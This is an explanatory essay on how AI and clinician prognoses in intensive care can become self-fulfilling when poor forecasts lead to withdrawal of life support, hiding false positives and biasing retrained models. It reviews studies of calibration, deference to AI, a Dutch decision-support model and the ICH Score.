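# Self-fulfilling predictions when AI forecasts justify irreversible interventions

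## What makes a prediction self-fulfilling, and why irreversible action hides the error

A self-fulfilling prediction leads people to act in a way that brings about the predicted outcome. This can happen in intensive care after a cardiac arrest. Patients who are revived usually remain unconscious at first because their brains went without oxygen. Over the next days, doctors try to forecast how far the brain will recover, using an examination, recordings of the brain's electrical activity, or a machine-learning model that analyzes those recordings. If the forecast is poor, doctors and family may agree to withdraw the ventilator or other life support. The patient then dies, and the chart shows a poor forecast followed by a poor outcome.

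Mertens, King and colleagues (2021), in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, build their argument around a fictional patient of this kind, a 62-year-old called Hans. His doctors expect that if he wakes at all, he will have a lasting disorder of consciousness and a very poor quality of life, and his family agrees to let him die. Mertens and colleagues think this decision can be highly reasonable, but they worry that if the forecast was wrong, nobody will ever find out, so neither the doctors nor the researchers who developed the test can learn from the mistake. Withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment is the major cause of death among these patients after the first 24 hours. *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments*, a scoping review of severe brain injuries, found that a poor neurological forecast was a central reason for withdrawing it.

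"Poor outcome" in this field typically covers death, a vegetative state and other prolonged disorders of consciousness. Hans's doctors mainly feared that he would survive in a terrible condition. He died instead, but their forecast still counts as a success because death is also a poor outcome.

### Merton's concept and its opposite

The sociologist Robert K. Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) tells a parable about a solvent bank in 1932 that is ruined when a rumor that it is failing leads depositors to withdraw their money. Merton defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as an initially false description of a situation that prompts new behavior, which makes the description true. A forecast about a bank can have this effect because it becomes part of the bank's situation, whereas a forecast of the return of Halley's comet does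 not affect the comet's orbit. Merton argued that such errors last because the prophet can cite what happened as proof of having been right all along. He called the result "a reign of error". Biggs (2009), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, records later names for the idea, including Karl Popper's "Oedipus effect".

Merton called the opposite case the "suicidal prophecy" in a footnote. The usual term now is "self-defeating prediction", meaning a prediction that leads people to prevent the predicted outcome. For example, a woman learns that she carries a BRCA mutation, which raises her risk of breast cancer. She has both breasts removed and never develops the cancer. Mertens (2024), in *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine*, points out that diagnostic and prognostic tests are meant to prompt action that prevents the bad outcomes they predict.

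Whether a forecast defeats or fulfills itself therefore depends on what people do with it, so the same model could produce either kind. Doctors give cholesterol-lowering drugs to people at high risk of a heart attack, which makes the predicted heart attack less likely. When a treatment is scarce or burdensome, they may instead reserve it for patients they expect to do well, which makes the forecasts more likely to come true. Withdrawing treatment after a poor prognosis is the extreme version of this practice.

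King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, identify four conditions for a self-fulfilling prediction. Someone must find the prediction credible, someone must act on it, the action must be able to affect what is predicted, and the predicted outcome must occur as a result. Credibility need not rest on evidence, since a family may defer to a doctor, and a doctor may accept whatever category a monitor displays. Even a very pessimistic forecast cannot fulfill itself if nobody uses it.

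### Transformative and operative cases

Merton's definition requires the belief to be false at the outset. That fits the bank, but it may not fit Hans, whose forecast could have been sound. Mertens separates these possibilities with two hypothetical coma patients, Avery and Blake, who both receive a poor prognosis and die after life-sustaining treatment is withdrawn. Avery would have died anyway, so the prediction changed only how Avery died. This makes it an operative self-fulfilling prediction. Blake would have survived without severe disability, so the prediction was transformative, turning a good outcome into a death.

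Avery's forecast can be called self-fulfilling even though it didn't change the result. King and Mertens support this with the example of a careless bonfire, which is the cause of a forest fire even if lightning would soon have started a similar one. There is also a more practical reason to include Avery. The two patients look identical on paper, so a definition that covered only Blake could be used only by someone who already knew what would have happened with continued treatment, which is unknown.

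Statisticians write Y1 for a patient's outcome if treatment continues and Y0 for the same patient's outcome if it stops. Before the decision, both outcomes are possible. Afterwards, one is the actual outcome and the other is the counterfactual outcome, which is what would have happened to the same person under the action that was not taken. The textbook section *Problem of causal inference* gives the example of Joyce, who lives another four years on standard treatment. She would have died after one year if she had received a new surgery, but nobody who watches her live those four years can know that. This difficulty is called the "fundamental problem of causal inference", and *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) is a standard reference for the name.

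In this notation, Avery's Y1 and Y0 are both poor, while Blake's Y1 is good and Y0 is poor. A forecast of Y1 should guide the decision about withdrawal, because the family wants to know what continued treatment would achieve. After withdrawal, the chart contains only Y0. For a patient who depends on life support, Y0 is almost always death, so observing it reveals almost nothing about Y1. *The risks of risk assessment* (2024) argues more generally that decision support needs "predictions under interventions", meaning forecasts of the outcome under each option that patient and doctor are considering. A model that forecasts what tends to happen to similar patients doesn't provide these, because those patients' outcomes depended partly on how doctors treated them.

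The table sets Avery and Blake beside two patients whose forecasts were good and whose treatment continued.

| Patient | Forecast | Action | Y1 (treated) | Y0 (not treated) | Outcome in chart | Forecast appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avery | poor | withdrawal | poor, unseen | poor | poor | correct |
| Blake | poor | withdrawal | good, unseen | poor | poor | correct |
| Third patient | good | treatment continues | poor | poor, unseen | poor | wrong |
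| Fourth patient | good | treatment continues | good | poor, unseen | good | correct |

Only the third patient's chart registers a mistake. Blake's forecast was just as wrong, and it appears correct.

### False positives and the usual measures of accuracy

"Positive" in this literature means a predicted bad outcome, as in a positive test for a disease. A false positive is a person, like Blake, who was predicted to do badly but would have done well without the irreversible action. If a test marks ten patients as hopeless and one of them would have recovered with continued treatment, that patient is a false positive.

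The false positive rate has a different denominator, the people who would have done well, and is the share of them who the test predicts will do badly. If 200 patients would recover with continued treatment and the test marks 10 of them as hopeless, the rate is 5%.

Two further measures apply to models that give a probability instead of a yes or no. Discrimination is how well a model ranks people by risk. Researchers usually report it as the AUC, the area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms. An AUC of 0.80 means that if we pick at random one patient who had the bad outcome and one who did not, the model has an 80% chance of giving the first a higher risk. Random guessing would score 0.50. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Among 100 patients to whom a well-calibrated model assigns a 30% risk, about 30 have the bad outcome. A model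 can have either property without the other. For example, halving every probability from a well-calibrated model would leave the ranking and the AUC unchanged, but the predicted risks would then be about half the observed frequencies.

All of these measures compare forecasts with recorded outcomes. Whether a forecast is a false positive depends on Y1, the outcome if treatment continues. When withdrawal follows the forecast, the evaluator has only Y0, the outcome after withdrawal, and counts Blake as a true positive, which distorts the measured error rate. Avery's case is no more useful than Blake's for judging the test. Mertens and colleagues stress that, without a way to tell the two cases apart, researchers cannot treat even a correct forecast of a poor outcome as evidence that the test works.

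### Reversible and irreversible action

King and Mertens say self-fulfilling predictions produce "errors without error signals". An error signal is any observation that shows something went wrong, usually an outcome that contradicts the forecast. They illustrate the problem with two imaginary police captains who receive daily forecasts of crime hotspots. Neither knows that a software bug has made the forecasts essentially random. One captain sends extra officers to the hotspots, the officers record more crime there, and after a month the forecasts look good. The other captain rotates different officers through the hotspots but keeps the level of patrolling the same. She finds no more crime there than elsewhere and starts asking what is wrong.

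The first captain's error stayed hidden for the whole month even though patrols are reversible. Reversibility makes it possible to expose a bad forecast, but does not expose it alone. If the captain spreads her officers evenly next month, the hotspots will vanish from the crime figures. Much of medicine works this way. Mertens describes a doctor who must give a drug within the hour, when the test for an allergy to it takes three hours. The doctor may reasonably take the risk. If the patient is allergic, the doctor will learn from the complications that this judgment call went badly.

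Blake's doctors get no such correction, because the only patient who could have proved the forecast wrong is dead. Explaining the problem to Merton's depositors might have saved the bank, because they did not understand that they were causing the collapse. Awareness would not help the doctors in the same way. Everyone involved in the coma case can know that withdrawing treatment will cause the death, and can choose it for good reasons, but the information about Y1 is still lost. The direct way to recover it would be to keep treating patients with a poor prognosis. For many of them, that would mean the kind of survival their families wanted to spare them. Mertens and colleagues conclude that good patient care often requires the action that destroys the evidence.

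Irreversibility comes in degrees, even when doctors withdraw life support. Doctors sometimes remove a ventilator expecting death, but the patient starts to breathe and survives, which Mertens counts as an error signal. The scoping review notes documented cases in which delaying withdrawal for organ donation gave patients time to survive and recover well. After death, some evidence may remain in the brain tissue, and researchers have explored whether an autopsy can confirm a prognosis. For the purpose of learning, an action is irreversible when the chance to undo it runs out before an error could appear. A decision to stop treatment is easy to reverse in the first minutes, but recovery from a coma can take far longer than a patient survives without support.

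The action is irreversible for the patient, but the hospital can always abandon a bad test or change its treatment policy, the rule or habit for deciding who receives a treatment. It needs a reason to do so, though, and the feedback it gets is one-sided. When a patient given a good prognosis survives in a vegetative state, staff and family see the mistake and remember it. They have no comparable memory of patients like Blake. Mertens and colleagues argue that this could make clinicians steadily more pessimistic, since they see only the errors that come from too much optimism. They present this drift as a risk and did not measure it, but the imbalance in feedback that would cause it follows directly from the table above.

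### The loop from forecast to retrained model

A hidden error persists when the record of it shapes later forecasts. The forecast gives a probability or category for a particular patient, and doctors, usually with the family, decide how to act on it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) analyzes models in which this decision follows a threshold, so patients on one side of it get the treatment and the others do not. The outcome then depends on both the decision and the illness.

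Hospital records mix the patient's condition with the staff's opinion of it. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence on how much of that opinion a model can pick up. Across about 42.9 million hospitalizations, models that used only administrative data and the activity of the care team, without laboratory results, vital signs or clinical notes, came close to published results for models with the full record. An early commercial model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, had an AUC of 0.62 on predictions made before patients met the criteria for the condition. When researchers excluded predictions that followed the first evidence of treatment planning, the AUC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance. That comparison needs some care because the exclusion also changes which patients and moments remain, and an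 updated version of the model lost only about 0.02 in a similar test. Still, a model trained on hospital records can learn what doctors already suspected, and in coma care that suspicion may also have influenced the outcome.

An evaluator then compares forecasts with recorded outcomes, and every death after withdrawal counts in favor of the forecast of a poor outcome that led to the withdrawal. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can keep good discrimination after deployment while its use harms patients. A good score also makes people more willing to trust the next forecast, which King and Mertens call a credibility feedback loop. Even if the model stays the same, doctors rely on it more, or earlier.

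Retraining creates a wider loop, which King and Mertens call an outcome feedback loop. Developers train a new version of the model on the accumulated records, which include deaths that the old forecasts helped to cause. According to Mertens and colleagues, retraining at best leaves the old bias toward false positives uncorrected and at worst strengthens it each round. The theory of performative prediction, which studies predictions whose use changes the data they are later judged on, describes when repeated retraining converges and to what. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a synthesis of that research, lists harmful self-fulfilling predictions among the risks and cites resuscitation decisions as an example.

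A self-fulfilling loop can involve more than one forecaster. Suppose researchers test a new model silently, hiding its output from doctors so that it cannot influence treatment. The doctors still use an older test, and when it wrongly predicts that a patient will not recover, they withdraw treatment and the patient dies. If the new model correctly predicted that the patient would recover with continued treatment, the researchers will score its forecast as an error because the patient died.

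## How clinicians' forecasts and AI forecasts turn into decisions to stop treatment

Doctors in intensive care mostly forecast survival by judgment. They rarely use severity scores for individual patients, according to *Subjective and objective survival prediction in mechanically ventilated critically ill patients* (Boeck, Pargger and colleagues, 2023). They still have to give families a prognosis, and their estimates, which are sometimes wrong even without AI, may affect whether treatment continues.

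### How well clinicians predict survival

Boeck and colleagues tested staff estimates of patient survival at five hospitals in Austria, France and Switzerland. Soon after each of 961 patients went on a ventilator, a nurse, a junior doctor and an attending physician (a senior doctor) each marked the patient's chance of being alive after 28 days on a scale from 0 to 100. About 26% of the patients died in that time. The staff ranked patients reasonably well, with an AUC of 0.78 for junior doctors, 0.75 for attending physicians and 0.74 for nurses. Statistical models that combined all the objective measurements scored between 0.67 and 0.72.

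The staff's calibration was much worse than their ranking of patients. Among patients they gave a survival chance of 60% or less, actual survival was about 20 percentage points higher than estimated, so a patient given a 20% chance had closer to a 40% chance. Doctors and nurses made the same error, and it appeared across hospitals, age groups, and medical and surgical patients. Good ranking is little help to a family, who need to know their own relative's chance of surviving.

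The staff's estimates were too pessimistic, and the true error may be larger than the one Boeck and colleagues measured. The researchers did not interfere with treatment, so their death count includes any patients who died because doctors acted on a low estimate. Those deaths make pessimistic estimates look more accurate than they were.

*Accuracy of physician and nurse predictions for 28-day prognosis in ICU* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports a more favorable result. Staff at one Shanghai hospital predicted, within 24 hours of admission, whether each of 312 patients would be alive on day 28. Doctors were right 90.1% of the time and nurses 64.4%. But yes-or-no answers can't show calibration, and the percentage correct depends heavily on how many patients die. In a unit where 10% of patients die, someone who predicted survival for everybody would be right 90% of the time.

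Doctors tend to trust their own forecasts. In *ICU physicians' and internists' survival predictions*, intensive care physicians deciding whom to admit reported high confidence in their estimates and admitted most of the patients they expected to benefit. Internists, who care for patients on the general wards, predicted survival more accurately, but the intensive care physicians' forecasts had more influence on who got a bed.

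That confidence is hard to reconcile with how much doctors disagree. In *The Perceived Likelihood of Outcome of Critical Care Patients*, 21 intensivists (specialists in intensive care) judged the same five written cases. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.15 on survival in intensive care and 0.22 on survival to hospital discharge, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If specialists differ this much about the same patients, many of their estimates must be inaccurate.

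Specialists disagree about brain injury too. In *Burying our mistakes*, Graham (2020) describes a survey in which 455 intensivists, neurosurgeons and neurologists judged one hypothetical patient's outlook at one year. About a third thought it was unfavorable, a third disagreed, and the rest were neutral. Eighty percent said they would be uncomfortable recommending withdrawing treatment from this patient. Many therefore recognized the uncertainty, at least when answering a survey.

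### Where doctors are pessimistic and where they are optimistic

Graham concludes from earlier research that physicians tend to be too pessimistic after brain injury, and Boeck and colleagues found the same in ventilated patients generally. But doctors tend to be too optimistic about terminally ill patients. In a classic study, Christakis and Lamont compared doctors' estimates with how long such patients actually lived. *Predicting survival and neurological outcome in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest using machine learning* reports that only 20% of those estimates were within a third of the actual survival time, 63% were too optimistic, and doctors overestimated survival about fivefold overall.

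The doctors of dying patients estimated a length of time, while the intensive care staff estimated a probability over 28 days, so their results are not on the same scale. The results don't show that doctors are generally optimistic or pessimistic, and they don't justify applying a correction from one setting to the other.

Optimistic and pessimistic errors in prognosis cause different harms. When doctors overestimate how long a cancer patient will live, they may delay conversations about the end of life or a referral to palliative care, which aims at comfort and quality of life. Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, cite research in which 40% of patients with advanced cancer died without receiving either. In intensive care, a pessimistic error can lead to the death of someone who would have recovered.

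Optimistic errors are also easier to find than pessimistic ones, because doctors can see when a cancer patient dies sooner than predicted. If treatment is withdrawn because of a pessimistic forecast, the patient's death hides whether the forecast was wrong. Boeck and colleagues could detect pessimism only because many patients with low estimates of survival lived.

### When a low estimate predicts death

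In 2003, Cook and colleagues published a study of what leads doctors to withdraw ventilators. As *Examining choice to cease mechanical ventilation* summarizes it, 539 of 851 patients came off the ventilator successfully, 146 died on it, and doctors withdrew it from the other 166. Withdrawal was more likely when the physician put the chance of surviving intensive care below 10% or expected severe cognitive impairment. Nanavaty, in *Why Physicians Withdraw Ventilatory Support in the ICU*, gives a hazard ratio of 2.51 for predictions of poor function after discharge, meaning that withdrawal happened at about two and a half times the rate seen without such a prediction.

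Apart from the use of drugs to support the heart and blood pressure, no measure of how ill the patient was significantly predicted withdrawal, which Nanavaty notes surprised the researchers. The largest hazard ratio he reports, 4.19, was for the physician's perception that the patient would not want life support. That perception is also a kind of forecast, and *Prolonging life and delaying death*, a commentary on intensive care, warns that physicians often assume what patients want without asking them.

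In *Clinician predictions of intensive care unit mortality*, a physician's estimate of less than 10% survival predicted death even after the researchers accounted for severity of illness and organ failure. Doctors may well notice something the measurements miss, but this result doesn't prove that they do, because it would also appear if their low estimates contained no information.

Suppose 200 patients have identical severity scores, and each has a 40% chance of surviving if treatment continues. A doctor tosses a coin to decide who gets a low survival estimate, and 100 patients get one. The hospital withdraws treatment from 60 of them, and all 60 die. Of the 40 who continue treatment, 16 survive. The other 100 patients all continue treatment, and 40 survive. Mortality is therefore 84% among patients with a low estimate and 60% among the rest. Adjusting for severity doesn't change this difference,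 because every patient had the same score. The low estimate would therefore appear to be an "independent predictor" of death, even though a coin toss determined who received it.

Two details in the real study fit this explanation, though neither proves it. First, low estimates had a greater impact among patients with less severe organ failure. These patients have the most to lose from withdrawal, since many of the sickest would have died anyway, but doctors may also have seen dangers in them that the scores missed. Second, the physicians' low estimates predicted death, while the nurses' did not, and physicians are usually the ones who recommend withdrawal. Physicians may simply have been better forecasters, as they were in Shanghai, although Boeck and colleagues found little difference between nurses and attending physicians in ranking patients.

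Only the counterfactual outcomes, with treatment continued, could show whether the low estimates were accurate.

### The hospital as a cause of withdrawal

Withdrawal doesn't depend only on the patient's condition, since similar patients face different odds of it in different places. Graham cites a study of six major Canadian trauma centers in which the share of early withdrawals (within three days of admission) ranged from 30.4% to 92.9%. *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments* reports an even wider range for withdrawal after brain injury in Europe, from 0% in the east to 96% in the north. Law, religion and the mix of patients must account for some of this variation.

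Some of the variation comes from individual doctors. The scoping review describes a survey in which physicians with enough experience of rehabilitation medicine more often expected a good outcome and chose to continue treatment, presumably because they had seen more patients in the later stages of recovery. Doctors also disagree about brain scans. When a radiologist and three specialists in neurological intensive care read early scans for damage from lack of oxygen, their agreement ranged from a kappa of 0.13 to 0.66. Clinicians may also adjust the forecast to fit the decision. Another study in the review, based on interviews, found that clinicians sometimes strengthened their prognostic opinion to match what they thought the family expected.

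In a 2026 conference abstract, *Machine Learning Models to Predict Withdrawal of Life-sustaining Therapy*, Cobler-Lichter, Delamater and colleagues directly tested the hospital's influence on withdrawal. They used data on 155,639 patients with severe traumatic brain injury from a national American trauma database covering 2017 to 2021. Doctors had withdrawn life-sustaining treatment from 20.8% of them, after a median of 46.4 hours. The researchers trained models to predict withdrawal and included each hospital's withdrawal rate as an input because they expected it to matter.

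The model reached an AUC of 0.875 with information available at admission and 0.896 with data from the whole stay. The researchers then ranked the inputs by Shapley scores, which divide a prediction among its inputs. The three most important were the patient's age, the best score on a standard coma scale in the emergency department, and the hospital's withdrawal rate.

Cobler-Lichter and colleagues conclude that a hospital's withdrawal culture matters irrespective of the patient's clinical condition. That is plausible, but a Shapley score measures how much a model uses an input, not whether the input causes anything. Hospitals with high withdrawal rates may receive patients who are sicker in ways the database doesn't record. Still, the model included many patients and a direct measure of consciousness, so such differences are unlikely to explain the whole association.

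The outcomes in a prognostic model's training data depend partly on which hospital treated each patient. Two patients with the same injury and the same chance of recovery can appear in the data as a death at one hospital and a survivor at another. A model trained on data from both hospitals may learn their treatment policies along with the biology of brain injury.

### What an AI forecast adds

Doctors have good reason to also consult a forecast that does not depend on their mood or their hospital's habits. Boeck and colleagues compared staff estimates with a standard severity score. Within each band of staff estimates, patients with low-risk scores survived more often than those with high-risk scores. So when a doctor is pessimistic about a patient whose score indicates low risk, the disagreement is a useful reason to hesitate.

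A model can also make the decision more mechanical, because it produces a number that a hospital can compare with a threshold. Physicians already used something like a threshold when they sorted patients by whether they had more or less than a 10% chance of survival. Suppose a hospital's protocol calls for a discussion of withdrawal whenever a model predicts survival below 10%. If the model's low predictions are 20 points too pessimistic, as the staff's were, a patient predicted to have a 9% chance has about a 29% chance. The model could still rank patients well, so a good AUC would not rule out this error.

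Statistical forecasts can also be too pessimistic. *Out-of-Sample Validity of the PROLOGUE Score* tested a statistical score for patients resuscitated after cardiac arrest. The score had a respectable AUC of 0.82, but it overestimated the risk of a poor neurological outcome when it predicted that risk to be at least 40%, as it did for 63% of the patients.

AI forecasts can also sway clinicians because they seem objective. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* discusses the concern that clinicians treat AI as an epistemic authority, a source they feel compelled to believe because of the amount of data behind it. They may then reverse a correct decision of their own. Yang and colleagues showed that a model trained on hospital records can pick up what doctors already suspected. In coma care, a doctor who sees such a model agree may therefore take this for an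 independent second opinion when it partly repeats the first.

Experiments outside intensive care suggest that AI suggestions can strongly influence clinicians' judgments. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The review rightly cautions against applying these figures to practice, since the product was simulated. Still, they show that expertise reduces deference without removing it, which matters for any rule that relies on a human reviewer to catch the model's mistakes.

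A 2025 experiment on ear infections, *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, found a similar gradient. Advice from an invented AI did more good than harm on balance, but it misled medical students most. On a measure where values above 1 indicate that the AI is drawing clinicians toward the wrong diagnosis, students scored 1.4 and clinicians with at least 11 years of experience scored 0.9.

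Results for prognosis are more encouraging. In *Multimodal deep learning model for prediction of prognosis* (2025), four doctors forecast the outcomes of 106 patients with inflammation of the brain or spinal cord, first without a model's help and then with it. The junior neurologist's accuracy rose from 74% to 83% and the senior neurologist's from 83% to 87%. The model alone scored 89%. Doctors who moved their forecasts toward those of a more accurate model were bound to improve on average, so these gains are little evidence of whether they would notice when the model was wrong.

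Parikh and colleagues came closer to measuring how forecasts lead to decisions. They gave 51 American oncologists three written cases of advanced lung cancer and asked how long each patient would live. When the oncologists answered again after seeing a survival estimate from a hypothetical algorithm, their accuracy rose from 54.9% to 75.8%. Accuracy was 82.3% when the estimate was a range in months, but only 56.8% when it just compared the patient with the oncologist's other patients, using a term such as "poor".

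A forecast counted as accurate if it fell within 33% of an established prognostic index, and the algorithm displayed a range in months centered on that same index. The rise in accuracy therefore mostly measures how far the oncologists shifted their forecasts toward the algorithm's. They shifted them substantially, even though they named the algorithm as the main basis for their forecast in only 19.6% of cases.

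The oncologists changed only 1.3% of their recommendations on advance care planning and 0.7% of those on palliative care. Parikh and colleagues suggest that the new forecasts may not have crossed the oncologists' thresholds for acting, or that the oncologists had anchored on their first answers. For the patient with the worst outlook, there was also little room for change, since 98% had already recommended advance care planning and 94% had recommended palliative care.

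This offers little reassurance about intensive care, because guidelines recommend both services for all three patients whatever the forecast, and neither service ends treatment. Decisions to withdraw treatment depend much more on expected recovery. However, the scoping review mentions a simulation in which MRI scans showed additional or more extensive damage in 81% of patients but did not consistently change decisions. Clinicians can take in new prognostic information and still do what they had planned. No participant in these AI experiments had to decide whether to stop life support, so the size of the effect on that decision is unknown.

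Godeiro Coelho, O'Phelan and colleagues surveyed 38 neurocritical care providers in September 2025 for *Providers' Perceptions of AI Integration in Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Treatment*. Sixty-five percent thought AI tools could help in discussions about withdrawal and the goals of care, but 87% were concerned about over-reliance, and 76% worried about errors in the existing data and publications. The survey was small, and it recorded opinions about potential use, not how these clinicians would behave when given a forecast.

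They most often named reduced variability as a benefit (58%), ahead of more accurate prognosis (45%). Variability could fall without prognosis becoming more accurate. If every hospital followed the same pessimistic model, variation between hospitals would fall, and more patients who could have recovered would die. Thirty-nine percent saw AI as support for less experienced clinicians, who were also the most easily misled in the mammogram and ear-infection experiments. In interviews for *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI* (2026), one cancer-care professional said they had already seen some reviewers "just buy the AI's decision instead of trusting their own assessment".

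### A Dutch system that predicts what colleagues would do

Thoral, de Metz and colleagues (2026), in *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process*, describe an Amsterdam system they built to help doctors decide whether to continue life-sustaining treatment. It predicts what other intensive care doctors would choose, rather than whether the patient will recover.

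The developers first asked intensivists at two Amsterdam hospitals which considerations matter, and settled on twelve. Six describe the patient's situation: age, frailty, life expectancy before admission, whether the patient is deteriorating or merely not improving, the burden of suffering, and the expected further stay in intensive care. Five are the impairments the doctor expects afterwards in the heart, lungs, kidneys, brain and digestive system. The last is whether the patient or family would probably find the expected disabilities acceptable.

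They then invited 75 doctors to judge 25 hypothetical cases made from combinations of these factors. Thirty-six doctors finished, including 26 intensivists and 10 fellows (doctors training in the specialty). For each case, they chose whether to continue treatment, continue it for a one-week trial, or withdraw it. A statistical model called a multinomial logit then estimated how much each factor influenced their choices.

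The model gives each option a score, which is always 0 for withdrawal. The scores for continuing (C) and for a trial (T) are each a constant plus, for every factor, a weight multiplied by the level the doctor enters. The predicted share of colleagues who would withdraw is 1 / (1 + exp(C) + exp(T)), so it grows as C and T fall.

The example patient is a 70-year-old with intermediate frailty whose life expectancy before admission was more than five years and who is not improving. Suffering is limited. The doctor expects a few more weeks in intensive care, followed by mild heart impairment, moderate lung impairment and slight to moderate neurological disability, with no kidney or digestive problems. The family thinks these disabilities might be acceptable. The table shows the prediction for this patient using the published weights, and how it changes with different entries.

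| What the doctor enters | Continue | One-week trial | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case as described | 56% | 35% | 9% |
| Same case, but the disabilities are probably unacceptable to the patient or family | 13% | 32% | 55% |
| Same case, but the doctor expects heart, lung and brain impairment each to be one level worse | 12% | 55% | 33% |

The large effect of the family's view is reasonable, since the decision should depend on what the patient would accept. The last row is more troubling because predicted support for withdrawal rises from 9% to 33% when only the doctor's forecast changes. A doctor who is too pessimistic enters that forecast and sees higher predicted support for stopping. The system has only estimated how colleagues who have not examined the patient would respond to the doctor's own forecast, yet the result looks like outside confirmation.

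Nobody can check the system's predictions against recovery either, because the cases were fictional and had no outcomes. They can only be checked against colleagues' choices. If all 36 doctors shared a mistaken belief about who recovers, the model would reproduce that belief and still fit the data well. This is a realistic possibility, because Boeck and colleagues found the same pessimism at all five hospitals in their study.

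One advantage of the design is that the training data include no deaths after withdrawal, so the model cannot count them as evidence that a condition is hopeless. Thoral and colleagues also argue that doctors find it hard to explain decisions about withdrawal, and that the weights make the reasons explicit. The screen shows each factor in green if it favors continuing treatment and in red if it favors withdrawing it. Practice varies widely between hospitals, so a doctor inclined to withdraw might learn that most colleagues would continue, or at least try another week, and this could save a patient's life.

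But the same display could push a doctor the other way. In Thoral and colleagues' example, only 9% of intensivists would continue treatment. The researchers acknowledge that the system may reinforce majority opinion, but say that showing a percentage instead of direct advice partly mitigates this. A junior doctor would find it hard to see that figure as anything but advice. The figure is extrapolated from 36 people at two hospitals in one city, who judged each case at a single moment and without a diagnosis. At the bedside, doctors reassess a patient repeatedly as the illness develops.

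Thoral and colleagues recommend testing the model with the general public and with patient associations, because in similar experiments the public chose withdrawal more often than doctors and nurses did. This would help show whose values the weights represent, but it would not test the expected impairments that doctors enter. Four of the paper's authors have ties to Councyl, which developed the technology. One owns the company, one co-founded it and two work there.

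Agreement among doctors could also reinforce itself. If doctors who use the system move toward the majority, a repeat of the experiment would find more agreement, and a model fitted to the new answers would show larger majorities. The system would then look more reliable by its own standard, even if its users forecast recovery no better than before.

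## What withdrawal studies found after brain hemorrhage and brain injury

Unlike the Amsterdam model, scores that predict death after a brain injury can be based on patient outcomes, but doctors' decisions influenced many of those outcomes. According to Graham, as many as 70% of deaths after acute brain injury follow a decision to withhold or withdraw life-sustaining treatment. To estimate how many of these patients would have recovered, researchers have to rely on patients whose treatment continued.

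Becker (2001), in *Withdrawal of support in intracerebral hemorrhage may lead to self-fulfilling prophecies*, studied 87 consecutive patients with bleeding in the upper part of the brain. Thirty died, 23 of them after doctors withdrew support. Of the 64 whose support continued, 7 died. When Becker added withdrawal to a statistical model of outcome, the other variables, including clinical condition and brain scans, lost their predictive value. Becker concluded that the level of medical support was the most important predictor of outcome.

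The result shows that a model fitted to these records can't separate the effect of the hemorrhage from the effect of stopping treatment. It doesn't show that any of the 23 patients would have survived with continued treatment. Death almost always follows withdrawal, so a variable that records withdrawal would dominate the model even if all 23 would have died anyway, like Avery.

Becker also surveyed neurology and neurosurgery staff about when care is futile, and showed them written cases without the outcomes. Morgenstern, Zahuranec and colleagues (2015) report in *Full medical support for intracerebral hemorrhage* that the clinicians generally saw no hope of a good outcome. Yet Becker found that some patients in the supposedly hopeless categories did reasonably well with aggressive treatment. This is more direct evidence of pessimism, although any forecaster would look too pessimistic if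 the cases were picked for their surprising recoveries.

### The ICH Score

Intracerebral hemorrhage, or ICH, is bleeding inside the brain. The best-known tool for predicting death from it is the ICH Score, which *The ICH score* (2001) derived from the records of patients treated in San Francisco in 1997 and 1998. A doctor can calculate it at the bedside by adding points for five facts known on admission, including the patient's score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which runs from 3 (deep coma) to 15 (fully awake).

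For example, a 65-year-old with a coma score of 7 (1 point) and a 40 cm³ hemorrhage (1 point) that has spread into the brain's fluid-filled ventricles (1 point) has a total of 3. The predicted risk of death within 30 days is the share of the original patients with that total who died: 13% for a total of 1, 26% for 2, 72% for 3 and 97% for 4.

The score does not account for decisions to limit treatment. If doctors stopped treating many of the original patients who scored 4, the 97% includes those deaths.

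Such deaths can distort the score even if doctors never use it, because doctors consider the same things the score counts, such as the depth of the coma and the amount of blood on the scan, when making their own forecasts. *Prognostication after intracerebral hemorrhage* (Witsch, Siegerink and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey of 77 German neurological intensive care units in which only 10% of neurologists used the score routinely.

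### Full support for at least five days

Morgenstern and colleagues tested the ICH Score at five American hospitals that usually gave patients with brain hemorrhage full care for at least five days. They enrolled 109 patients with a coma score of 12 or less and no plan to limit treatment in that period, such as a do-not-resuscitate (DNR) order, which tells staff not to attempt resuscitation if the heart stops. The ICH Score predicted that 50% would die within 30 days, but 22 patients (20.2%) did.

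Lower mortality could mean only that more people survive with severe disability, so the survivors' condition also matters. Of the 107 patients with known outcomes at 90 days, about 27% had died, 21.5% were bedridden and needed help with all daily activities, and 21.5% had moderately severe disability. The other 30% had a good outcome, meaning they could at least walk without another person's help. The number with a good outcome doubled from 16 at day 30 to 32 by day 90, so a judgment at one month would have missed about half of these patients.

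Selection could also explain the low mortality. Of 417 patients who were ill enough for the study and had no earlier DNR order, the researchers missed 148 because they received a DNR order before day five, and another 160 for other reasons, such as having no family available to give consent. The patients with early DNR orders were older than those in the study (73 versus 62) and in deeper comas (a median coma score of 5 versus 7). Morgenstern and colleagues argue that their comparison is partly protected against this selection because the ICH Score already adjusts expected deaths for severity.

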